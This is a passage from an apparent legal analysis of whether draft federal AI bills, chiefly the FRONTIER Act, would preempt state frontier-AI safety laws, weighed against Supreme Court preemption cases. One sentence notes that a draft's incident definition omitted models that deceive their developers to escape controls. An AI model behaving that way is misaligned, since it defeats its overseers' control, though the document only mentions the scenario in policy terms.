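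*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the most balanced version of this criticism. It calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but argues that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further, saying in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives up existing child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. That overstates the case, because an ordinary consumer protection statute does not specifically regulate the development of AI, and the draft did impose federal duties in return. But a child safety law that required companies to test chatbots before release would have been at real risk of preemption.

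The Examiner's reporter wrote that the draft would not override state laws such as SB 315, but the sponsors disagreed. An FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize", meaning replace with federal versions. The draft's text supports the sponsors on duties that apply before deployment, such as assessing a new model's risks, but is less clear on reporting incidents that occur after release.

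The clause was therefore narrower than the moratorium but broader than the federal duties in the same draft. The sponsors evidently accepted part of the criticism. After seven weeks of feedback, they narrowed the preemption and introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June version, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors also dropped the June ban's three-year expiration, which states might have valued, so section 9 is permanent unless Congress repeals it.

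### The Senate talks and the November proposals

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a more demanding federal law combined with broader preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected to overriding state laws in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, asking instead for a strong federal floor that states could exceed. In separate principles, Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow preemption only if the federal law met minimum conditions, and only for the specific functions Congress chose to take over.

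Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the safety rules should go. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election.

The House proposals became more favorable to state regulation after the Democrats' victory. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Both bills would make federal law a floor, so states could keep or pass stronger rules.

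A floor would remove the dispute over "new", since it wouldn't matter when a state had acted. Judges would instead have to decide which law is stronger, which is not always obvious. Under the July bill, developers must report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, while the state laws count theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A state rule with a shorter deadline than the federal one would be stronger on timing but weaker on coverage. Congress faced the same problem when it preserved "more stringent" state medical privacy laws in 1996, and the federal health department had to write a multi-part definition of the phrase. The final text of either proposal will need to specify whether courts should compare whole statutes or individual duties. Illinois's audit requirement could survive a comparison of individual duties even if its incident-reporting rule did not.

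## Step three: test for conflict between the two sets of duties

A state duty that survives an express preemption clause can still fail if it conflicts with the rest of the federal law. Judges first ask whether it is impossible for a company to obey both laws. If it is possible, they ask whether the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do. The impossibility test is fairly predictable, and the three frontier laws would pass it almost everywhere. The obstacle test is much harder to predict because it depends on what a judge takes the federal purpose to be.

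### When a company cannot obey both laws

In 1925 California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil by weight, to keep out fruit picked too early, which turns rubbery instead of ripening. From 1954, growers in South Florida worked under federal marketing orders that defined maturity by picking date, size and weight, not oil content. Some Florida avocados met the federal standard but failed California's, and the growers sued.

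Florida avocado growers lost their preemption claim by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). They could probably have satisfied California by leaving the fruit on the trees past the earliest picking date that federal rules allowed. Justice William Brennan wrote that complying with both sets of rules would be impossible if federal orders forbade marketing any avocado with more than 7 percent oil while California excluded any with less than 8. The Court also rejected the growers' argument that a federal certificate protected their fruit from stricter state rules.

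Drug labels produced two harder cases. In 2000, Diana Levine went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected the antinausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein, a method called IV push. The drug reached an artery, she developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. A jury found that the maker, Wyeth, had not warned adequately about IV push and awarded $7.4 million. Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the exact text of its label.

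In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment for Levine by six votes to three. An FDA regulation let a drug maker strengthen a warning as soon as it applied for the change, without waiting for approval. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier injections that ended in amputation, so Wyeth had data to act on. The FDA could still have rejected the new warning afterward, but the Court required "clear evidence" that it would have done so, which Wyeth did not have.

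Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed a severe neurological disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years. They sued the manufacturers over inadequate warnings. But federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, and the FDA read its rules as forbidding generic manufacturers to strengthen a warning on their own. In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), five U.S. Supreme Court justices found that the manufacturers could not obey both state and federal law.

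The makers could have asked the FDA to work out a better label with the brand-name company. Justice Thomas held that this did not matter, because the test is what a company could "independently do under federal law". Otherwise almost every conflict would disappear, since a company can always ask an agency to rewrite its rules or Congress to amend a statute. Thomas conceded that the result would make little sense to the two women, because federal law would not have blocked their suits if their pharmacists had dispensed the brand-name drug.

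These cases support a working rule that a company can obey both federal law and a stricter state duty if it can meet the state duty without federal permission. If the company first needs a federal official to use discretion in its favor, the state duty is preempted, even if the official might well have agreed. A state also can't defend the duty by arguing that the company could have left the market. The Court rejected that argument in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) because a company could avoid almost any conflict that way.

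### Deadlines, secrecy and audits

Different reporting deadlines almost never make it impossible to comply with both laws, because a developer can work to the shortest one. The June draft of the Great American AI Act allowed 15 days for reports to a federal AI center, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but a developer could have met the shorter limits in New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act removes that difference, because its deadline is 72 hours from when the developer has a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

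The two sets of duties would truly conflict only if federal law forbade early reports or forbade developers to tell the states. The July text from the U.S. House does neither. It requires the new Under Secretary to restrict access to developers' reports, but that duty binds the Under Secretary, so a developer could still send the same facts to California.

Publication duties could come closer to a conflict. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but developers remain free to publish that material, so this permission does not make a state publication duty impossible to obey. Federal classification rules, however, prohibit disclosure. If a developer and government scientists test whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons, the government might classify the results. SB 53 would let the developer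 leave them out because it allows redactions needed to comply with federal law. Under a state law with no such exception, the developer would be in the same position as the generic drug makers in *PLIVA*. It could ask the government to declassify the results, but under *PLIVA* the need to ask is enough to establish impossibility.

A company can undergo both the federal and Illinois audits, though doing so would be inconvenient. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on compliance with their safety frameworks, in terms very close to those in Illinois's law. One firm could probably do both audits if it also checked the Illinois transparency duties that the federal audit omits. The largest developers would also need a review by a federally licensed organization at least every six months. That review would assess whether the framework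 is adequate, whereas the Illinois audit checks whether the company followed it. If the federal reviewer recommended a change, the company could revise its framework and publish the new version.

The result would change if federal law let only licensed organizations see a model's weights or internal records. An Illinois auditor without a license would then need federal permission to do the work. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security measures such as on-site review, but it does not limit access to licensed organizations.

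An emergency order could actually make it impossible to comply with both sets of duties. Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even a developer's internal use of a dangerous model. If the developer had promised monthly safety tests of that model in its published framework, state law would require tests that the order forbade. Federal law would preempt the state duty while the order lasted. The Secretary could avoid this conflict by exempting safety tests, since the bill allows orders limited to particular uses.

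### How the states accept federal compliance

The states' provisions for accepting a designated federal standard could prevent many of these disputes. California's Office of Emergency Services designates standards by regulation, and a federal incident-reporting standard can qualify even if it does not require reports to California. A developer that tells the office it will follow the federal standard complies with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. New York's provision also covers only incident reporting, while Illinois's can cover the state's whole Act if the federal standard includes independent audits.

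The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would be a good candidate in all three states because they have the shorter deadline and cover stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. The bill's annual audit might satisfy Illinois too. The June draft was a worse match. Its 15-day deadline suited only California, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that its definition of an incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls. A California official could reasonably have found the draft stricter than SB 53 in one respect and weaker in another.

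The mechanism depends on a state agency's decision, so a developer can't use it to force the state to accept federal compliance. It still helps the state in court, because a judge is less likely to see a reporting rule as an obstacle if a developer can satisfy it by obeying federal law.

However, treating a federal lapse as a violation of SB 53 could invite a preemption challenge. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced state claims that a company had misled the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. If California fined a developer for a poor report to the Under Secretary, the developer would cite that case. California could reply that the FRONTIER Act gives states a role in enforcement, since it lets state attorneys general sue for federal penalties. But the bill also bars them from starting such a suit while a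 federal one over the same violation is pending. California could seek a second fine under SB 53 without waiting for the federal suit to end, and a judge might see that as an obstacle to the federal enforcement scheme.

### What makes a state law an obstacle

The obstacle test comes from *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Pennsylvania required adult immigrants to register with the state every year, pay a dollar and carry an identity card that police could demand to see. Congress then created a single federal registration, with fingerprinting and confidential files but no card to carry. An immigrant could easily comply with both laws, but the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's because it stood in the way of the "full purposes and objectives of Congress". The Court concluded that Congress had wanted one national system that would protect the liberties of law-abiding immigrants. Justice Harlan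 Stone dissented, arguing that nothing in the federal act conflicted with Pennsylvania's.

The formula gives little guidance by itself, because most statutes have several purposes and Congress rarely pursues any of them without limit. Three later cases about cars and boats make it easier to apply. Each depended on whether Congress or an agency had chosen a balance that the state law would upset, or had only set a minimum.

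In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against Alexis Geier, who was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord, which had no airbag, hit a tree. For that model year, the Department of Transportation required carmakers to put passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic belts, in only some of their cars. It had rejected an all-airbag rule in favor of a mix of devices, phased in gradually, so that carmakers would develop better ones and the public would accept them. The Court reasoned that a state duty to install airbags in every car like Geier's would have defeated that mix.

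Thanh Williamson died in a collision while riding in the back of a Mazda minivan. Her seat had only a lap belt, and family members with shoulder belts survived. The federal rule let carmakers install either kind of belt in that seat. Mazda argued that *Geier* therefore barred the family's suit, but in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) all eight justices who took part let it proceed. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had also written *Geier*, found that the Department of Transportation thought shoulder belts were safer but declined to require them mainly because of the cost. He reasoned that if a judgment about cost were enough to displace state law, nearly every federal safety standard would become a maximum.

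In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had made no rule on propeller guards. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and died when its propeller struck her, and her husband sued the engine's maker under Illinois law for not fitting a guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them, because the accident data did not justify a rule. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the suit could go ahead. The Coast Guard had neither found guards unsafe nor decided that states should not require them.

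An agency that declines to regulate therefore leaves state law in force unless it also decides that nobody should regulate. This weakens an argument developers would probably make, that Congress must have wanted companies to be free of any duty it considered but left out of the final bill. If the record shows only that the sponsors lacked votes or evidence for the duty, *Sprietsma* supports the state.

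Wyeth also made an obstacle argument, claiming that a jury could not demand a stronger warning because the FDA had already weighed the drug's benefits against its risks. But the agency had given no more than passing attention to IV push. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that Congress had enacted an express preemption clause for medical devices but never for prescription drugs, although it knew about lawsuits over them. Breyer wrote separately that the FDA might use regulations to specify when a label's requirements are a ceiling as well as a floor.

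If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary's published reasons for a rule could matter as much as the rule itself. A developer that wants a ceiling should ask for one, with reasons, during the comment period. A state that opposes a ceiling should ask the agency to describe its rule as a minimum.

### Whether judges should reason from purposes

Justice Thomas agreed in *Wyeth* that Levine should win, but his separate opinion attacked the obstacle test at length, mainly on constitutional grounds. The Supremacy Clause makes federal laws supreme, and a bill becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. In his view, a judge who strikes down a state law because of a committee report, an agency's comments or a general sense of what Congress wanted gives the force of law to something that never went through that process.

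Thomas also thinks the test rests on a mistaken view of how legislation works. A statute often goes only partway toward its goal because its supporters needed votes from people who wanted less. A judge who then strikes down state laws to advance the goal further undoes that compromise. In *Geier*, his example, Congress had stated that the purpose of the car safety law was to reduce deaths and injuries, and it had preserved common-law liability for companies that met federal standards. The Court relied instead on the department's explanation of why it wanted a mix of devices.

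The practical defense is that Congress can't foresee every state law that might undermine a federal program, so no list of barred laws would be complete. If the department's mix of devices was lawful, it would be strange if any state could end it by requiring airbags in every car. Breyer argued in *Geier* that Congress and agencies ordinarily would not want to allow a serious conflict with their own rules, so judges need not wait for a formal statement that such conflicts are barred. The answer to the constitutional objection is that the source of federal law in *Geier* was a binding regulation, made under power that Congress had delegated, and the department's comments were evidence of what that regulation did.

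That answer works well for *Geier* but much less well for *Hines*, where the Court drew partly on public sentiment and on bills that Congress had not passed. The obstacle test is most defensible when a court can identify a specific federal choice that the state law would reverse.

The test remains good law. When Thomas repeated in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that the Court should abandon it, only Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him. But the majority in that case held that a conflict with federal enforcement priorities is not enough for preemption, and most of the current justices put the text first. A developer therefore needs to identify a provision in the federal law that the state duty defeats, and would be unwise to rely on a general purpose such as national uniformity or American leadership in AI.

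### If the federal law is a floor

A federal floor is the easiest case for the states. The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline would let states keep stronger rules, so Congress would have expected companies to face duties beyond the federal ones. Illinois could keep its audit even if federal law required none, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if the federal deadline were 15 days.

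The July version of the FRONTIER Act is less clear. Its preemption clause covers three subjects, so the obstacle test would matter mainly for state duties outside the clause, such as a shutdown requirement, and for existing duties that survive because they are not "new". The bill directs the Under Secretary to set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks, which gives the states a good but not decisive argument against conflict. Similar wording helped California in *Florida Lime*. But the standards under the car safety law were also minimums by definition, as the dissenters in *Geier* pointed out, and Geier still lost.

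Other parts of the bill look more like a balance. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a state required developers to reduce that risk as far as technically possible, regardless of the lost benefits, a developer could argue that Congress had chosen to weigh the two. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set size thresholds that exclude developers whose work poses no catastrophic risk. If a state regulated those smaller companies, they could argue that Congress had deliberately spared them. The state could answer that Congress had merely focused the federal government's limited attention on the greatest danger, which is closer to *Sprietsma*.

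Even if a federal law clearly sets only a floor, a state duty could interfere with a specific federal choice. The July bill lets a developer delay its public report on a model that it supplies under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, if the Under Secretary gets the report at once. SB 53 requires the public report when the developer releases the model. California could argue that the developer may redact anything sensitive, but even a redacted report could reveal that the model exists, which may be the secret. This is among the stronger obstacle arguments against the frontier laws because it rests on a particular provision with an obvious purpose. A floor bill with the same provision would need to specify whether its protection for stronger state laws extends to this case.

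### If the federal law is a ceiling

When Congress writes a ceiling into the statute, a stricter state duty fails, and the only dispute is over what the ceiling covers. Cases are difficult when a developer claims that an ordinary federal rule also acts as a ceiling.

Suppose that the Under Secretary requires developers to publish summaries of their safety tests, and a state requires them to publish the full methods. The outcome would depend on why the federal rule stops at summaries:

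- The Under Secretary finds that full methods would show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. The state rule would then defeat a federal safety judgment, and *Geier* favors the developer.
- The Under Secretary thinks full publication would be useful but not worth the expense. *Williamson* favors the state.
- The Under Secretary studies the question and puts off a decision for lack of evidence. *Sprietsma* favors the state.

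If the Under Secretary gives no reason, the state should usually win, because under *Wyeth* a court will not assume that an agency struck a careful balance on an issue it barely considered. The agency also could not easily supply a reason later. In *Wyeth*, the Court gave no weight to the FDA's claim that federal law set a ceiling, partly because the agency had reversed its long-standing view without a reasoned explanation.

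### If a federal official can block or clear models

Congress could also give a federal official power over the release of individual models. A developer whose model had passed federal review would argue that no state could block its release, as Gibbons argued that New York could not keep out his federally licensed steamboats. The argument's success would depend on whether federal clearance grants a right to release the model or only removes a federal prohibition.

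Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get clearance before releasing a model. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the model no longer presented such a risk.

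If the Secretary never acts against a model, that inaction does not license it. It resembles the Coast Guard's decision not to regulate propeller guards, except that the Secretary may not even have looked at the model. Lifting an order does not license the model either, because it returns the developer to its earlier position, in which state law applied.

Under the bill, large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current statement naming their principal owners. This is the bill's closest equivalent to a licence, but the Under Secretary would not evaluate the model or authorize its release when a company filed the statement. Gibbons's licence, by contrast, expressly authorized his boat to carry on the coasting trade.

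A developer facing a state ban would have a better argument from the limits in section 8. Congress would have allowed shutdowns only for imminent risks, for short periods and with a right to a hearing. If a state could ban the same model indefinitely for a lesser risk, those limits would mean little. The developer could cite *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), in which Massachusetts restricted its own purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had given the president power to adjust sanctions as events required, and the Supreme Court held that the state's fixed and broader penalty undermined this flexibility. The comparison is imperfect because *Crosby* concerned foreign policy, where the Court gives states less room.

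The state could respond with section 8's exclusivity clause. It makes emergency orders the only way any "department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States", including the president, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The drafters considered who else might try to stop a model and named only federal actors, so a textualist judge would probably read the clause as not restricting the states.

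The result would probably depend on what the Secretary had done. If the Secretary had never examined the model, a state ban would have a reasonable chance of surviving. If the Secretary had restricted the model and then let it back on the market with specified safeguards, a state ban based on the same danger would reverse a specific federal decision, and a court would be much more likely to strike it down. State duties to report incidents or publish a framework would be safe either way, because they don't keep the model off the market.

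The September Senate proposal, which would also let the government block unsafe models, might go further. Stan reported that companies could challenge a block in federal court and that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Senator Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so the effect of clearance would matter most if that provision were removed.

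If the final version only let officials block unsafe models, it would work much like section 8. If developers needed approval before every release, the closest comparison would be FDA drug approval, which did not protect Wyeth. Thomas explained in *Wyeth* that a ban on selling unapproved drugs does not give the maker of an approved one an "unfettered right, for all time," to sell it with the same label. Similarly, if a bill barred anyone from releasing a model without clearance, getting clearance would lift that federal bar and leave state law in place. To create something like Gibbons's licence, Congress should provide that a developer with clearance may release the model throughout the United States.

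Even that wording would not free the developer from all state rules. The Court said in *Florida Lime* that no state may completely exclude federally licensed commerce, but it held that a licence does not by itself displace stricter state regulation. A state could not ban a licensed model outright, but it could probably require incident reports. The Court also suggested that, although California could set a higher standard for avocados sold there, Florida, where they were grown, might not be able to use one to stop certified fruit from leaving the state. Many frontier developers are based in California, so a California rule that stopped them from releasing a licensed model anywhere would be more vulnerable than a New York rule about the model's use in New York.

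The ownership filing requirements in New York and Illinois would be a closer question. They can keep a large developer's model out of the state, but any developer can remove that bar by filing a form. The state also has no discretion to favor one company over another, whereas New York did favor one when it granted the steamboat monopoly.

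## Step four: ask whether federal law occupies the field

A state duty that closely matches a federal one will often survive the conflict tests. A developer's remaining argument is field preemption, which can displace even state laws that agree with federal law. The idea goes back to *Varnville*, the South Carolina freight case, but courts now ask whether Congress meant to exclude the states. They seldom find that it did, as Justice Alito observed in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020).

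### Two ways to show that Congress took over a subject

The modern test comes from a dispute over grain storage. A partnership named Rice kept grain in federally licensed warehouses in Illinois. In 1944 it complained to the Illinois Commerce Commission that the warehouses overcharged, favored some customers and mixed good grain with bad. The warehouses replied that the federal Warehouse Act had ended the state's authority over these matters.

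The Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947) describes two main routes to field preemption. Federal regulation may be "so pervasive" that courts infer Congress left states no room to add to it, or the federal interest in a subject may be "so dominant" that courts assume federal law excludes state law. Because states had long regulated grain warehouses, the Court began with the presumption against preemption.

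The warehouses still won on most points, because Congress had changed the statute. The original 1916 act deferred to state warehouse laws. Bankers hesitated to lend against federal warehouse receipts because they had to track the laws of 48 states to know what a receipt was worth. In 1931 Congress removed the deference to state law and made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority "exclusive with respect to all persons securing a license". The Court said that if Congress had only removed the deference, the case for keeping state rules that did not conflict with federal ones would have been strong. But the word "exclusive" and the committee reports persuaded the Court that Congress had gone further.

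Illinois lost its power over nine matters that the federal act regulated "in any way". One was storage rates, even though the Secretary's only power over rates was to suspend or revoke the licence of a warehouse that charged too much. Illinois kept its power over three matters that the act did not address, such as approving the issue of securities by warehouses. Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by Justice Wiley Rutledge, dissented. He would have let Illinois enforce any rule compatible with the Secretary's licensing powers, and he objected that the Court was displacing a large body of state law before anyone knew how Illinois would apply it.

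### Why a state cannot simply copy the federal rule

Federal law requires many foreign nationals to register with the government and carry proof of registration. In 2010 Arizona made it a state crime to break those federal rules. The state argued that its law had the same aim and standards as federal law. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), holding that once Congress occupies a field, "even complementary state regulation is impermissible." Congress had written a full set of registration rules, including the penalties, and the subject touched on foreign relations, so there was evidence for both routes in *Rice*.

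The Court worried that a second enforcer can change how a law works in practice. Arizona could have prosecuted people whom federal officials had decided not to prosecute. It had also ruled out probation, which federal law allowed. A state law that copied a federal deadline for reporting AI incidents would raise a similar concern, because the state could fine a developer whose late report federal officials were willing to excuse.

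However, the Supreme Court held in *California v. Zook* (1949) that a state law is not automatically invalid because it is identical to a federal one. A court must first find that Congress wanted its own law to be the only one in the field. In 1976, for example, the Court upheld a California law against employing unauthorized workers because Congress had then shown only "a peripheral concern" with the subject. In *Arizona*, the Court declined to block a requirement that police check the immigration status of some people they stopped, partly because Congress had encouraged states to share such information.

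### Nuclear power and the reasons for a state law

The federal government closely regulates the construction of nuclear power plants to protect people from radiation. California refused to approve new plants until it found that there was an adequate way to dispose of their spent fuel. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court said that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", but it upheld California's law. It accepted that California's concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste could become very expensive to run. Whether a state law fell within the federal field therefore depended on the state's reason for passing it as well as on what it regulated, and California would have lost if it had stopped the same plants because it feared radiation.

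Virginia tested the limits of that approach. A site at Coles Hill contains 119 million pounds of uranium, the largest known deposit in the country, but the state bans uranium mining. Federal safety regulation of uranium from private land begins only after the ore leaves the ground. It covers milling, which extracts the usable uranium, and the storage of the radioactive waste left behind. A company that wanted to mine the site argued that Virginia's real aim was to prevent the milling and waste storage that would follow. The ban survived by six votes to three in the Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but the justices split into three equal groups over the state's motives:

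- Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that field preemption generally depends on what a state did, not why. He thought that searching for legislators' hidden intentions invites error and threatens federalism.
- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that the ban was valid whatever its purpose, because Congress had left private mining unregulated. But she thought Gorsuch's broader warnings about motive were unnecessary. In her view, the inquiry in *Pacific Gas* was proper because California was regulating something that the federal government also regulated closely.
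- Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito, would have let the company's suit continue. His dissent in the Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* argues that a state may not regulate an open field with the purpose and effect of controlling an occupied one. Virginia had not offered any reason for its ban besides safety.

SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* notes that the decision did not settle when judges may consider a state's purpose. Gorsuch's view had only three votes, and the other six justices were willing to consider purpose at least when a state regulates an activity already under close federal control.

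States could not use California's defense in *Pacific Gas* for the three frontier laws, because those laws' definitions and duties are openly about catastrophic risk, but they might use it for other laws. Suppose Congress occupied the field of catastrophic AI risk and a state then stopped new data centers until its grid could supply them without raising household bills. The state would be in much the same position as California in 1983. If its legislators had said they wanted to slow the training of dangerous models, a developer could cite Roberts's dissent. The state would reply that building a data center is a step removed from training a model, as mining uranium is from milling it.

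### Oil tankers and the duty to report accidents

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 120,000 tons of oil off the coast of Cornwall, in England. Congress responded with the Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972, and Washington State passed tanker rules of its own. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court found two different divisions of power within that one federal act:

- Title I allows the Coast Guard to manage vessel traffic and protect local waters but does not require it to. States may make rules for local hazards, unless the Coast Guard has made its own rule on the subject or decided that there should be none.
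- Title II requires the Coast Guard to regulate the design, operation and crews of tankers, and leaves no room for the states.

Washington therefore lost its design standards but could require tugboats to escort certain tankers through Puget Sound.

Washington wrote stricter tanker rules after the Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The rules were challenged by a trade association whose members operated more than 2,000 tankers. Thirteen governments complained to the United States that different federal and state regimes would create "uncertainty and confusion". The lower courts upheld nearly all of the rules, but in *United States v. Locke* (2000) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down four of them and sent the rest back for further review.

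Three of the four rules, on crew training, crew members' English and the number of people on watch, fell within the field that *Ray* had found in Title II. The training and language rules would also have affected how a company staffed a ship from the start of a voyage, possibly thousands of miles from Washington.

The fourth rule is the closest precedent for the incident reports that the frontier laws require. Tankers bound for Washington had to tell the state about collisions, groundings, fires, near misses and certain equipment failures anywhere in the world. Each report had to include any known causes and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. Washington defended the rule as similar to the federal one. Justice Kennedy wrote that it is "not always a sufficient answer" to say that state rules supplement or mirror federal requirements, and he quoted *Varnville*.

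*Locke* shows that a field can be as small as one kind of report. The field in this part of the case came from a separate federal statute on accident reports, not from Title II. That statute told the Coast Guard to decide which accidents vessels must report and how, and the Supreme Court concluded that Congress meant the Coast Guard's regulations to be the only source of reporting duties on those matters. The Court pointed to the burden of extra reports and the risk that an honest operator would unintentionally break a state rule. It was also troubled that Washington State was regulating conduct outside its borders.

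Kennedy also refused to apply the presumption against preemption, because Congress had regulated shipping since 1789. He pointed out that the sentence in *Rice* stating the presumption begins with "So" and follows a statement that states had traditionally occupied the field.

The state also relied on two savings clauses in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which preserved state power to impose "additional liability or requirements" relating to oil discharges. The Court read them as protecting only state rules on liability and financial responsibility for spills, the subject of the part of the act where they appeared. It did not believe Congress would have undone a settled national scheme so indirectly.

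### How *Locke* would apply to AI incident reports

*Locke* would help a developer if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. The July House text would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents and would allow the Under Secretary to require further details by regulation. This resembles Congress's instruction to the Coast Guard. The state frontier laws also require reports of incidents outside the state.

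The states have good answers. They could invoke the presumption against preemption, because Congress has no long history of regulating AI developers and *Franklin* concerned only express clauses. They could also argue that the burden is different, since a tanker's captain may visit many ports and cannot easily learn the law of each one, while the few companies that train frontier models have legal departments and can follow whichever state's reporting deadline is shortest. The reporting statute in *Locke* had no clause on state reporting rules, whereas section 9 of the FRONTIER Act specifically mentions incident reporting and bars only "new" state obligations. If "new" means later than the Act, a judge who found the field occupied would have to explain why Congress spared the existing rules in one section and silently abolished them in another.

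If Congress enacted the same reporting duties without a preemption clause, the states would find *Locke* much harder to distinguish. They would have to rely mainly on the presumption against preemption and on any role the federal statute gave them.

### How large an AI field could be

The narrower the field, the easier it is to show that Congress occupied all of it. Apart from incident reporting, there are three plausible ways to describe a field under the FRONTIER Act.

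Frontier catastrophic risk is the field that best fits the July bill. The bill would regulate how developers assess that risk, what they publish about it, who checks their work and what happens in an emergency. Most of the duties in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would fall inside this field. Their whistleblower protections might not, because the bill does not address whistleblowing. California and Illinois could compare these protections to Illinois's power to approve securities, which the state kept in *Rice* because the federal act did not deal with it.

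Model development would be a much larger field. It could include state rules on disclosing training data or testing a small company's hiring model for bias, neither of which the bill regulates. *Rice* is a poor precedent for a field that large, because the Court let Illinois regulate the parts of the warehouse business that Congress had not regulated.

The claim that Congress has occupied the whole field of AI is not credible, because the exceptions in section 9 assume that states will keep legislating on many uses of AI.

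### The evidence for a field in the FRONTIER Act

The best evidence for a federal field is how much the bill would regulate. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing the organizations that review them. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. The Under Secretary could order extra reviews of the largest developers at any time and would have to revoke a licence if, for example, an organization's methods became obsolete.

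Emergency powers would be even more centralized. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue a suspension order, and only the US attorney general could sue to enforce it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could spend up to ten years in prison. A developer could argue that Congress would not build such a system and then let each state run its own.

A statute's detail does not by itself show that federal law occupies the field, because complicated subjects need detailed statutes. The bill also regulates models less directly than Title II regulates tankers. Under Title II, the Coast Guard writes rules for the ships themselves, while the bill would mostly have developers write their own safety frameworks and let others check them.

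The word "exclusive" helps developers less than it helped the warehouses in *Rice*. The 1931 amendment made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority exclusive over every warehouse with a federal licence, whereas the exclusivity clause in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act binds only federal officials.

The limited ban in section 9 is stronger evidence against field preemption. If the rest of the Act already excluded states from regulating catastrophic risk, the list of three barred subjects would be almost entirely redundant. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court said that an express clause supports an inference, though not a conclusive one, that Congress did not mean to displace state law on other matters. A developer would cite *Arizona*, where the Supreme Court said that an express clause does not prevent "the ordinary working of conflict pre-emption principles". But that statement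 concerned conflicts, which Congress cannot always foresee. If Congress had wanted to exclude states from the whole subject, it could have said so in the same section.

The four exceptions in section 9 also favor the states. They limit only that section, and *Locke* shows that the Court may read such exceptions that narrowly, but they are still evidence that the drafters expected some state AI laws to remain.

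The bill would also make a licensed review organization immune from federal and state claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a single federal claim for willful misconduct. The drafters plainly knew how to remove state law from a subject completely, and they did not do so for developers' safety duties.

### What state enforcement of federal law shows

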